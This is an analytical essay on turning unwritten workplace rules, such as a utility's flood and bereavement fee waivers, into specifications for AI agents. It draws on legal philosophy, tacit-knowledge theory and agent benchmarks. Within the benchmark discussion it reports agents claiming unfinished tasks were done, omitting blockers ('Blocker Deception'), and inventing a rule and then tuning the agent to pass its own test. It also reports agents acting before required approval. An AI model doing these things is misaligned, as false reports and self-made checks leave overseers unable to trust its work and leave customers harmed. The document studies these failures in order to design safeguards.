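Kleene never cited 205 rules, and Asada and colleagues couldn't tell whether Kleene had overlooked them or the right situations had never arisen. This matters for exceptions in particular, since a rule about floods could go unused for years and still be correct. The company had deleted only 37 of its 544 rules by the end of the study.

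The extracted rules also differed from what reviewers had written. The researchers traced 12 rules closely and found that Kleene's later comments relied on 56 separate clauses in them. Only two of these were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added something to what a reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. In one case, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum for the number of items in a list. The extracted rule added that an unlimited list could slow down or overload the system. Two months later, Kleene used this added reason to object to a different piece of code, which was then changed.

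The objection may well have been sound, but the reason came from the model. Under Hart's test, the original comment is some evidence that the team has a rule, although one person's complaint doesn't show that the others share the standard. The reason the model added isn't evidence of a rule until the team adopts it.

Kleene's extraction process checks that a new rule makes the AI reviewer object to a bad example, but not that the reviewer stays silent when an exception applies. Asada and colleagues later constructed five cases that fell under an exception written in the rule. Given the rule, the model still asked for a change it shouldn't have in two cases, and given only the original discussion, it did so in four. The sample is tiny, and the model sometimes had other reasons for its request, but writing an exception down evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it.

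### Practices that are regular but wrong

Some local food stamp offices used to cap the number of applicants they interviewed each day. People lined up early, and once the line reached the cap, the office turned everyone else away. Howe reports that the federal regulator disapproved because people with jobs couldn't keep coming back. In 2000 the regulator required agencies to schedule an interview for anyone they didn't see on the day they applied.

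The quota might well pass Hart's test. A caseworker who let in ten extra people could expect complaints from colleagues who had to stay late, and might have agreed that the complaints were fair. In that case the office did have a rule. Passing the test shows that a group holds its members to a standard, but not that the group has the authority to set it. Hart treated a rule's legal validity and its moral rightness as two further questions.

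The same applies to discrimination. Suppose the clerks at one of the utility's branches never offer the bereavement waiver to customers who need an interpreter, and scold colleagues who do, because those calls take too long. This is a rule among the clerks, with a clear condition and strict enforcement, and an agent trained to match past decisions would learn it. A specification should record it as practised behaviour and mark it as something to stop. It doesn't count as intended behaviour just because everyone at the branch would defend it.

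An analyst therefore has to ask staff whether they treat a practice as a rule, and ask someone with authority over the policy whether the institution should keep it. Only that person can decide, and only within the limits of the law. The analyst may need to ask the second question about flood relief too, because nobody has established how much discretion the supervisors have.

Learning rules from many past decisions doesn't avoid the problem. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, report that in 2023 nearly half of all denials of food assistance in the US were improper or came without adequate notice. They also quote a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. If a system like that learned from past denials, many of them would have had these same flaws.

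Performance records can make a bad practice look good. Missouri's automatic denials improved its rate of deciding applications on time, because every denial on day 30 counted as a timely decision. A process map built from the state's log would show an orderly path from application to decision, but it would omit Holmes's 13 attempts to get through unless somebody added the call center's records.

### How agents cope with unwritten workplace knowledge

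Most tests of AI agents leave out this side of work. *CoworkerBench*, a study described below, cites *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which reviewed 522 prominent benchmarks and found that fewer than a quarter were described as testing anything organizational, such as knowing whose approval a decision needs.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing their colleagues. The 100 tasks are technically easy. Across eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. They passed 61.3% of the organizational checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, completed 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all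 three.

In one task, the agent schedules programs for a television station and has to move a show in which an advertiser has bought time. It may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The best agent did everything else correctly, but in two of its three attempts it made the offer too early. More reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but it reduced mistakes like this one, where the agent does something it should have held off on, by only 10%.

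Professionals who did some of the same simulated workdays scored well below the average agent on most checks, but about the same on discretion. They were new to the company and working against a fast clock, so their scores are a poor guide to how a clerk with 20 years' experience would do.

These results probably overstate how well agents would handle tacit exceptions such as the utility's flood relief, which nobody there has put in a document. Every check in *CoworkerBench* refers to something the agent could have found out, and the rule about the sales manager was in a contract among the agent's files. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a test of purchasing agents with the same limitation, because the researchers put the invented company's rules, including its procedures for exceptions, in documents.

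*Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on software whose documentation is incomplete. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, mainly when their default guess happened to be right. Agents with experience that matched the current software always succeeded. After the software changed, however, agents with the old experience succeeded only 23% of the time, which is worse than having none. In 92% of these failures, they told the user that the task was done. An agent that had learned to enter 99999 as the postcode to get a waiver could make the same mistake if the utility introduced a proper waiver code and stopped testing for that postcode.

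*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) found less trouble with outdated rules. The customer-support agents it tested did much better with old versions of a policy than with a missing one, possibly because the current version was usually there as well. Most of their failures came when they already had the right rule. They guessed the value of a field, closed a case early or passed it on when they should have asked the customer a question. Recovering the bereavement rule would therefore help little if the agent didn't then find out whether there had been a death.

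Sometimes the rule is known, but the agent lacks the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent can't judge whether an action is allowed because that depends on facts about the organization that it can't see. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a colleague everything in a folder without mentioning that some of the files are restricted. Flood relief would raise the same problem even if the utility wrote the rule down. The supervisors know which streets flooded because they live nearby, but the billing system has no field for that information.

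Having a second model review the agent's work may not help much. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of checks. Four objected to fewer than half of the days the agent had failed. When the models approved a day on which the agent had failed a fair check, they didn't mention the lapse in 47% of cases, and in 39% they described what the agent had done and called it right. One model approved the early offer to the advertiser on the grounds that the slot was the agent's to schedule. If the utility's agent replaced a widow's 99999 with her real postcode, a reviewer like this could easily praise it for correcting the address.

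## Whether tacit knowledge can be written down as rules

Suppose an analyst asks the utility's supervisors to write down their rule for flood relief. If they reply that nobody has ever asked, the analyst can probably learn the rule by interviewing them for an afternoon. If they say it would take months because no two floods are alike, the company has to decide whether the rule is worth that much work. Or they might say that nobody could write it down, because they know a deserving case when they see one. If they're right, no specification can contain the rule.

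People use "tacit knowledge" for all three situations, so they often treat evidence that nobody has written something down as evidence that nobody could. The claim that some knowledge can't be written down at all needs separate support, and there are four well-known arguments for it.

### Skills and the people who apply rules

The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the argument:

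1. A skilled person relies on many details while attending to something else. A cyclist watches the road and relies on muscle movements that they couldn't describe.
2. Nobody can rely on a detail in this way and study it at the same time. A batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.
3. Any instruction leaves a gap that the learner has to close by their own effort.
4. So skilled people know things that they can't tell.

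Polanyi concedes that studies of people's movements can identify some of the details, and that this helps in training. The second premise therefore limits what people can describe while they work, but not what they or an observer could describe afterwards. The third premise is true of every instruction, even one that can be written down, such as "charge 1.5% of the balance".

His example of medical students is closer to office work. They can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to recognize the disease only by examining patients. A supervisor who reads a customer's letter and sees at once that the house has flooded may have a similar skill.

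Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Ryle's explanation is a regress:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first.
2. A person can choose and apply a rule intelligently or stupidly.
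3. To apply it intelligently, they would first have to consult a rule about applying rules, then another about applying that one, and so on forever.
4. People do act intelligently, so at some point they must apply a rule without consulting another.

Philosophers still disagree about what this proves. Snowdon (2003) rejects the standard view that Ryle showed that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* responds to other critics that Ryle was attacking the narrower idea that intelligent action requires a separate inner act of considering a truth.

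The dispute matters little for specifications, because the regress concerns applying a rule rather than writing one. Ryle even says it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for a skilled person's actions. Even if the utility wrote down its flood rule in full, an agent could still apply it stupidly, like the customer-support agents that had the right policy but guessed the value of a field.

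### Cases that nobody foresaw

H. L. A. Hart's argument is about language and foresight. It appears in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, and its main example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture":

1. A rule meant for many people and occasions has to use general words.
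2. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and rules for interpreting them use general words too.
3. Nobody can foresee every combination of facts, so rule-makers haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.
4. So any rule will at some point leave a case open, and somebody will have to choose.

Better drafting can't remove the problem, because part of the problem is that the rule-makers' aims are incomplete. They decided that quiet in the park mattered more than cars, but they never weighed that quiet against a child's electric toy car. They could define "vehicle" rigidly enough to settle every future case, but Hart objects that this means "blindly prejudging" cases they know nothing about.

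The legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further and held that the words of a rule never settle a case by themselves, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. In Fuller's counterexample, local people want to mount a military truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose gives no reason to keep it out.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, applied Ryle's ideas to software. By a program's "theory" he means the knowledge that lets its programmers explain how it relates to the world, justify each part and respond well to requests for changes. His argument runs as follows:

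1. A program has to change as the world around it changes.
2. Changing it well requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. Nobody can state criteria for this resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.
4. So the theory exists only in the programmers, and no document can contain it.

Naur calls a program dead once the team that had its theory breaks up, even if it still runs every night. By his definition, the late-fee program has been dead for a long time. He considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone.

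His main evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it and received the annotated code, extensive design notes and advice from the original group. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The original group spotted these at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the structure useless.

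This is one case, told from memory or at second hand, and it supports a weaker conclusion than Naur's. The documentation discussed at length the features that the second group overlooked, so the knowledge had been written down and capable readers failed to use it. That is closer to the case of Ryle's chess player than to a case of knowledge that nobody can express.

Naur also warns that a new team's theory will probably differ from the original one. This difference matters less to an institution that wants rules its present managers will defend. He recommends discarding the old program and solving the problem from scratch, which is similar to deriving a specification from the law and using the old code only to check it.

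### What people can state when somebody asks

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what makes it hard to state. Relational knowledge is what people could describe with some effort, somatic knowledge is a bodily ability such as balancing on a bicycle, and collective knowledge belongs to a society and is absorbed by living there. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that the first two kinds can be explained in principle. He holds that collective knowledge can't be, "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

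Most of what the utility's staff know is probably relational. One cause of relational knowledge is what Collins calls mismatched salience, in which one person doesn't realize what the other needs to hear, and the other doesn't know what to ask. For example, a supervisor might explain late fees without mentioning floods.

Such knowledge can stay unwritten for a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported quality factors of up to 400 million (a higher figure means a longer ring), while no laboratory elsewhere got above about 50 million. A Glasgow team passed 100 million in June 1999, after the two groups had exchanged visits and the Glasgow team had spent a final week working beside a Moscow physicist. One of the team then repeated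 the measurement in California with no Russian present. Collins expects much of this knowledge to become explicit as scientists understand their experiments better, so the 20 years of failure didn't show that the method couldn't be written down.

New tacit knowledge also keeps appearing. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) reports that early builders of one type of laser succeeded if they copied colleagues who mounted a heavy component upside down above the electrode. People widely understood only later that this worked because it kept a wire short. Any single piece of such knowledge can be made explicit, but by then people have developed others. A complete specification of the utility's exceptions could therefore be out of date within months.

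The same paper lists eight reasons why gravitational-wave physicists ignored an unorthodox article, seven of which came from the physicists. For instance, they had never heard of the journal or the author, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. So experts can state many of their reasons when somebody shows them a concrete case, but they couldn't easily give a threshold, such as how much mutual citation is too much.

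The bereavement waiver has a similar problem. Clerks would agree that a widow is bereaved, but they may not agree about a man whose ex-wife or dog has died. A definition won't settle every case, but a manager can decide these two and add them to a list. Hart accepts that English courts have built up rules as definite as any statute from individual cases. He also points out that a rule ending in "unless..." is still a rule.

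A list doesn't settle cases that aren't on it, but the utility needs answers only for cases that arise. It can estimate how often something new will turn up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good:

```
chance that the next case is of a new kind
    ≈  kinds seen exactly once / all cases so far
```

At thirty waivers a month, two years of records contain 720. If nine kinds of bereavement appear only once in them, the chance that the next case will be a new kind is about 9/720, or 1.25%. The manager would then get a new question roughly every three months, as long as customers' circumstances don't change much.

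Open texture also affects only part of the process. The condition `DAYS-LATE > 30` is either true or false for any number entered. The uncertainty arises earlier, when a clerk decides whether a customer counts as "bereaved" and therefore whether to type 99999.

### What interviews achieved in the expert-system era

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were a large practical test of how much of their knowledge experts can put into words. Their builders, called knowledge engineers, interviewed specialists and turned the answers into explicit rules for a program to follow.

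*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) reports that several systems had reached expert-level performance in scientific and medical inference. These results were good enough to refute the idea that expert judgment generally can't be put into words, but the systems worked only on narrow tasks. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a class of systems that includes MYCIN, which diagnosed illnesses and recommended treatment. Each system concentrated on a single task, and its rules often didn't specify the limits of its knowledge.

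Putting specialist knowledge into programs was slow from the start. In the first version of DENDRAL, a chemistry program, the atomic weight of carbon was part of a function's code, so programmers had to change the function for each new element or isotope. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a 1984 book on MYCIN, recalls that adding specialist knowledge was already an obvious bottleneck. Nearly a decade later, *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) still called the demands on experts and engineers a central problem in both building and maintaining such systems.

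*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, found that builders often relied too heavily on textbooks and on experts' accounts of how they solve problems. Such accounts can be wrong, as when the Dutch benefits expert described a step that didn't exist. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, adds that programs built from rules gathered this way couldn't determine when breaking a rule was legitimate, a judgment that flood relief requires.

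This history fits the view that writing down tacit knowledge takes too much work at least as well as the view that it is impossible. If a project ends because the expert has no more time, nobody learns whether another hundred interviews would have finished the job. Language models have since reduced the work of drafting rules and finding gaps in them, as Centific's system did for labelling guidelines. The utility may therefore be able to complete rules that a knowledge engineer in 1985 would have abandoned.

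### Learning a practice without stating it

The utility could also skip the rules and train a model on its supervisors' past decisions. Computers learned to recognize faces this way, although nobody can say how people do it. In *AI and Body Knowing*, Lowney (2026) regards the success of such systems as strong support for Polanyi's account of knowledge.

A machine may be able to do a task for which nobody can write the rules. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, although the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never drive cars. He believed driving depends on bodily skills that nobody can turn into instructions. Lowney recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins made the same prediction because he thought driving depends on collective knowledge.

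A trained model would help the utility mainly by recognizing cases. It could learn that "we've been at my sister's since the river came up" describes a flooded home, though no rule-writer would think to list that phrase. It might also pick up exceptions that supervisors forgot to mention in interviews. But it can learn only from what is on record. Collins and Thorne argue that experts form much of their judgment in conversations that language models have no access to. If supervisors agreed on the limits of flood relief while talking in a corridor, that conversation would not be in the log used to train the model.

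In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts learning from examples for tasks like face recognition, but objects to using it to relearn what people could simply have told the system. One of his cases is a commercially approved program for detecting skin cancer that was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles.

A similar error could occur with flood relief. If one branch handled most of the past floods, a model might learn to waive fees for that branch's customers. The condition "branch is Riverside" would look wrong to anyone who read it in a written rule, but in a trained model somebody has to suspect the error and then construct test cases that expose it.

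Correcting the model is harder too. To stop giving relief on second homes, management can add one clause to a written rule, but with a trained model it has to assemble new examples, retrain, and check that nothing else has changed. A customer who is refused relief by the model also can't find out which condition they failed to meet, which makes the refusal hard to appeal.

Kambhampati compares such systems to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching. The comparison fits current agents less well, because they accept written instructions as well as examples. The utility could write down who gets relief and rely on the model's training only to recognize from a letter that a home has flooded. Management could then inspect and change the written policy. Some of the policy would still be hidden in the model, because its training would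 determine whether a damp cellar counts as a flood.

### How many floods it takes to settle a wildfire

Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts might matter to the supervisors, such as whether water entered the home, whether the family had to leave and whether the county declared an emergency. If relief requires some set of these facts to be true, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. The analyst can find the right one by asking the supervisors whether they would reverse the fee in ten cases, each with a different fact false and the other nine true.

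If the rule could take any form, the analyst would need a decision on each of the 1,024 combinations of facts. The number of cases needed therefore depends mostly on what kind of rule the analyst expects, and the analyst can't get that expectation from the cases.

Real floods can also combine several possible reasons for a reversal. If every past flood brought water into homes, an evacuation and an emergency declaration, the log can't show which of these the supervisors cared about, and a thousand more reversals after similar floods wouldn't help. Asking the supervisors about ten imaginary customers who each faced only some of these conditions would help more.

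The log is more useful if the company only wants to get ordinary floods right. Suppose a proposed rule agrees with the supervisors in all of 300 randomly chosen past cases. A rule that was wrong 1% of the time would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true error rate is probably below 1%. But 300 accounts from one flood may reflect a single decision by one supervisor, in which case they provide little more evidence than one case. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so it may not hold for a wildfire, since none of the past cases was one.

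Here are four rules that could all match every flood in the utility's records:

| Reverse the fee if... | Family evacuated from a wildfire | Family forced out by a burst pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Water entered the home | Fee stands | Fee reversed |
| The county declared an emergency | Fee reversed, if it declared one | Fee stands |
| The family had to leave home | Fee reversed | Fee reversed |
| The company's equipment made the damage worse | Fee stands, unless its power lines started the fire | Fee stands |

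Flood cases can't show which of these rules is right, however many there are, but the reason for the relief might. If the longest-serving supervisor remembers that it began because evacuated customers weren't getting their bills, that reason also covers families who fled a wildfire. It doesn't cover a family that stayed home but lost a week's wages because of the smoke, since that family would still have received its bill.

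The supervisors may also never have had a reason that extended beyond floods, or each might give a different one. Hart's argument would then apply, and there would be no existing answer to recover. The company has never considered how much money it would give up for customers affected by fire, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide. A model trained on the flood reversals would charge or waive the fee anyway, and the log would record this as an ordinary decision.

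## When a recovered specification is explicit enough for an agent

The utility now has three extracted rules, a manual that contradicts one of them, and some exceptions its staff described. Nobody can say why type S accounts are exempt, and the next disaster may not be a flood. The company could never hand over the work if an agent needed a complete specification. Its clerks never had one, so it is more useful to ask whether the specification is good enough for particular cases.

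### A definition of sufficiency

An agent working from a specification may decide a case itself or escalate it to a person. The specification is sufficient for a set of cases if the agent can keep the expected cost of mistakes and reviews within a limit the institution accepts.

```
expected cost  =  chance of error × cost of error, summed over the cases it decides
               +  cost of a review × number of cases it escalates
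```

The same text can be sufficient for one set of cases and not for another. LF-1, LF-2 and LF-3 may be enough to set fees in an ordinary month, but they aren't in a month with a flood. They don't help with opening accounts, because they don't specify who should be type S.

An incomplete specification can be enough if the agent recognizes which cases it doesn't cover. With the instruction "if a customer mentions a disaster, hold the fee and ask", an agent can handle floods, wildfires and burst pipes even though the instruction doesn't settle who gets relief. But including every rule may still not be enough, because the agent may read the rules and not follow them.

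The natural starting limit is the burden of the present process, including its mistakes. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies must measure whether a person or an automated system is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit, and they treat this evaluation as part of due process. They warn of a case in Michigan, where an automated system accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefits of fraud and was wrong 93% of the time.

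A limit on the total number of mistakes is not enough, because thirty bereaved customers could suffer nearly all of them while the total stays low. The institution may want a separate limit for each group that an error would hurt badly. If the law forbids a result, savings elsewhere don't make it acceptable.

### How programs and agents handle a gap

A program does only what its code states. The late-fee program charges flooded customers every time, and anyone who looks at their bills can see that. An agent given the same rules fills the gaps with its own defaults, which are habits and general knowledge from its training. Those defaults may serve the rule's purpose, as when the agent reads that a customer's husband has died and holds the fee, but they may also create a new policy, such as a payment plan the company has never offered.

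Different models fill the same gap in a policy differently. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the written policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights but allows every passenger to change cabin. It doesn't say whether a passenger can upgrade and then change the flight. Some agents made both changes and others refused, and either reading is defensible.

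Cao found seven such tasks among the airline's 50. The three models tested, all from 2025, succeeded on 37% of attempts at these tasks and 51% at the rest. GPT-5 dropped the most, from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on these, while the other two models dropped about five points each. GPT-5 was the best of the three on the other tasks, so a stronger model isn't necessarily better at guessing what an unclear policy means. Seven tasks are too few to conclude much more.

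In a benchmark, these failures are partly unfair because the grader accepts only one of several reasonable answers. Like the grader, an institution's managers have a preference they never wrote down, and they will be unhappy with an agent that guesses differently.

Some gaps do no harm because the software closes them. The benchmark's retail policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks because the software didn't allow the disputed second change to an order. The airline's policy was more complicated and its software checked less, so Cao can't separate the effects of the two. Still, the utility could easily copy the idea. If the billing system blocked changes to postcode 99999 without a supervisor's approval, an agent tidying addresses couldn't remove a widow's waiver, even if it didn't understand what the postcode meant.

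### When to escalate

An agent should escalate a case when the chance of error times the cost of the error exceeds the cost of a review. With *p* for the chance of error, *C* for its cost and *R* for the cost of the review:

```
escalate if  p × C > R,   which means  p > R / C
```

Suppose a review costs $20. If the utility puts the cost of wrongly charging a bereaved customer at $400, counting the complaint and the distress as well as the refund, the agent should send a case for review when the chance of error is above 5%. If an error costs only the $30 refund, that threshold rises to 67%, and the agent should decide almost everything itself. The agent therefore needs the costs as well as the rules. Neither the code nor the manual contains these costs, so somebody at the company has to set them.

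The rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 8%, because escalating removes less of the risk.

It also treats each case separately, although one answer can settle many. If asking the billing manager a question costs $20 and the answer settles 100 cases with $400 at stake in each, the agent should ask even when its chance of being wrong is only 0.05%. Agents should therefore ask about rules much more readily than about individual customers.

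In the next example, the total cost depends heavily on how many exceptions the agent notices. Of 10,000 cases, 9,500 fall under stated rules, which the agent applies with a 1% error rate. The other 500 are exceptions that no rule mentions. The agent escalates the exceptions it notices for review and gets the rest wrong. Each error costs $400 and each review costs $20.

| Exceptions spotted | Errors under the rules | Exceptions missed | Total errors | Cost of errors and reviews |
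|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 500 | 595 | $238,000 |
| 80% | 95 | 100 | 195 | $86,000 |
| 95% | 95 | 25 | 120 | $57,500 |
| All | 95 | 0 | 95 | $48,000 |

Sending all 10,000 cases to a reviewer who is always right would cost $200,000. An agent that never notices an exception is therefore worse than no agent, and it has to spot at least 20% of the exceptions to break even.

Raising the share of gaps the agent notices from 80% to 95% would remove 75 errors, while halving the 1% error rate on the stated rules would remove only 47 or 48. An institution whose rules are already this accurate therefore gains more from an agent that notices more gaps than from another round of extraction. However, 1% is optimistic given how extraction tools have scored.

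An agent that notices more of the unusual cases usually also flags more ordinary ones by mistake. Raising the share it notices from 80% to 95% saves the company $28,500, which would pay for unnecessary reviews of 1,425 ordinary cases, or 15% of them.

The weak point is *p*, because the agent has to estimate it. Unclear wording may make the agent doubt its reading of a rule, but nothing prompts doubt about an exception that no document mentions. A widow's account with no note on it looks like any other late account, so an agent could be 99% confident and wrong. The 80% and 95% in the table therefore need to be measured rather than assumed.

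### Whether agents follow the policies they have

The 1% error rate also may not hold. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including utilities and government benefits. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but did so while following the required procedure in only 13.8% of all runs.

In one task, a customer reports an unauthorized payment to a bank. If the bank wants the report confirmed in writing, US rules require it to tell the customer so and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice, so a check of the final record would pass both.

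The grading is strict, since any lapse, however minor, fails the whole run. A language model judges the requirements that software can't check mechanically. The runs outside the 13.8% that passed would therefore not necessarily have harmed anyone or broken the law. Even so, four fifths of the runs with the right result had at least one procedural fault, which is far too many to attribute to overly strict grading alone.

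Having the policy at hand doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a business customer complains about an outage. The company's policy is to offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declines, one credit of 50%. The customer declines the extension and asks for a refund. Agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials under each of three setups, but the required credit appeared in the log in only 20, 14 and 20 of them. Going straight to a refund may be reasonable customer service, but it departs from the company's policy. The test covers only one scenario, though it is very close to the utility's situation.

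The form of the specification seems to matter. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the τ²-bench policies into workflow graphs. A second model, the verifier, tracks each request's progress through the graph and, at each customer message, sends the agent the step that is still missing. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. In telecoms, where the procedures have the most steps, it rose from 19% to 61%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the extra checking.

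*PolicyGuard* (2026) takes a related approach. Before any action that changes a record, a second agent reads the whole conversation and either allows the action or blocks it and names what is missing. For the utility, one check might be "before changing a postcode from 99999, confirm that the waiver is recorded elsewhere". The second agent can only check requirements that somebody has written down.

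### Whether agents notice what is missing

*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of specification recovery by agents. In each of 53 tasks, an AI developer gets a business's records, such as handbooks, emails and call transcripts, and has to build a customer-service agent from them. In some tasks, 20 to 25 of the requirements are not in the records, and the developer can learn them only by questioning a simulated client.

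The best developer, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the evaluation. Agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%, but the expert already knew the correct policy, so the gap overstates how far the models are behind a human developer who starts from the same records.

Conversation with the client made up only 0.3% of the developers' actions, and no developer asked more than four questions in the runs that Shi and colleagues examined closely. Each question came from a visible conflict, such as two records that disagreed or a reference to a missing document. One developer wrote its open questions in a planning file and never sent them. Another searched three times for a memo, concluded that the gap was "inherent to the task", and delivered its agent without a figure that the client would have supplied at once.

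Builds whose developers asked no questions scored 0.16 on average, and builds whose developers asked four or more scored 0.50. Developers that ask may also be more careful in other ways, so the questions probably don't account for the whole difference. In the worst response to a gap, a developer couldn't find a document, made up the rule, put it in its own test, and adjusted the agent until the test passed.

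At the utility, then, an agent may well raise the conflict over day 30, where two records disagree, but never ask about floods, which no record mentions. We can't tell from the benchmark how often agents notice such an absence, because every requirement in it exists somewhere. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure whether developers notice gaps in the specification itself.

An agent can also notice a problem and not report it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

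The behaviour in these tests would undermine escalation in any job, though the tests didn't involve late fees or benefits. If an agent can't open the list of flooded streets but reports that it has processed all the fees, it has treated 200 exceptions as ordinary cases. It is safer to have the software escalate automatically when a required file is missing than to rely on the agent to mention it.

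### Marking the rules

The evidence so far suggests that an institution should validate both the specification and the agent's use of it before handing over real cases. The work starts with a status for each rule:

- A rule is *confirmed* if somebody with authority over it accepts it for a reason other than its presence in the code.
- It is *disputed* if two sources conflict.
- It is *unexplained* if the code contains it and nobody knows why.
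- It is *obsolete* if somebody with authority has decided that it should no longer apply.

Google Cloud's extraction tool works similarly. Every rule starts as "Awaiting review", and a reviewer can change it to "Validated", "Pending validation" or "Obsolete". Only validated rules go into the specification for the new system. "Pending validation" covers both disputed and unexplained rules, even though they need different work. A disputed rule needs a decision between known alternatives, while an unexplained rule needs a search for its origin and a safe default in the meantime.

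Each mark should include the approver's name, the date and the source of authority, such as an article of law or a manager's decision. If the source of authority is blank, the rule isn't confirmed, even if it looks sensible.

Automatic approval can leave most rules with no human approver. Sedigin and colleagues' system sent under a third of its rules to managers. It scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities and approves the rule automatically if the lowest score is 4 or more. It rejects any rule that scores 1 on any quality and sends the rest to a person, along with any rule that the model inferred instead of finding in the text.

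Using the lowest score is sensible because a good average can hide one serious flaw. But none of the five scores measures whether the institution wants the rule. This omission matters less for Centific, whose rules come from its clients' written guidelines. LF-1 comes from code, and it would score very well for clarity even if it repeats a mistake about day 30. Rules from code should therefore need a person's approval, whatever their score.

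### Looking for holes before the agent starts

Cao identified all 17 gaps in the airline and retail policies from the text alone, before looking at any agent's behaviour. The method puts four questions to each clause, and the utility could ask them about its own rules:

| Question | What it turns up for the late fee |
|---|---|
| Does the clause cover this situation? | Nothing covers floods |
| Does it cover the edges? | It isn't clear whether a payment that arrives on day 30 but clears on day 32 is late |
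| Does it combine clearly with other clauses? | If supervisors reverse a fee and the bill stays unpaid, next month's run may charge it again |
| Does it assume something unstated? | "Bereaved" has no definition |

Lahiri describes a check for a different fault, a specification that accepts wrong results. The check alters a known correct result and tests whether the specification rejects the altered version. Experts had rated as "strong" a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element in the answer to appear in both lists. An empty answer meets this requirement even when the lists share elements.

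The utility could easily make the same mistake. An agent that never waives a fee would comply with a bereavement waiver rule that says "Every waived fee must belong to a bereaved customer." The analyst can expose the fault by taking a real waiver from the records, changing the fee from $0 to $30 and confirming that the changed record still satisfies the rule. The corrected rule must also require the waiver.

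When one of these checks reveals a gap, the answer belongs in the policy rather than in a note on one case. The maintainers of τ²-bench, working independently of Cao, revised the same seven tasks for a new version, but they revised each task separately and didn't change the airline's policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers. A billing manager who settles each unusual bereavement case by email could end up with similar contradictions within a year.

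### Running the agent beside the old process

The next step is a parallel run, in which the agent decides real cases but its decisions have no effect. Staff carry on as before, and the institution should compare the agent's decisions with the final outcomes after corrections and reversals. Comparing them with the program's output alone would only repeat a parity test, and would mark the agent wrong for correctly waiving a flooded customer's fee.

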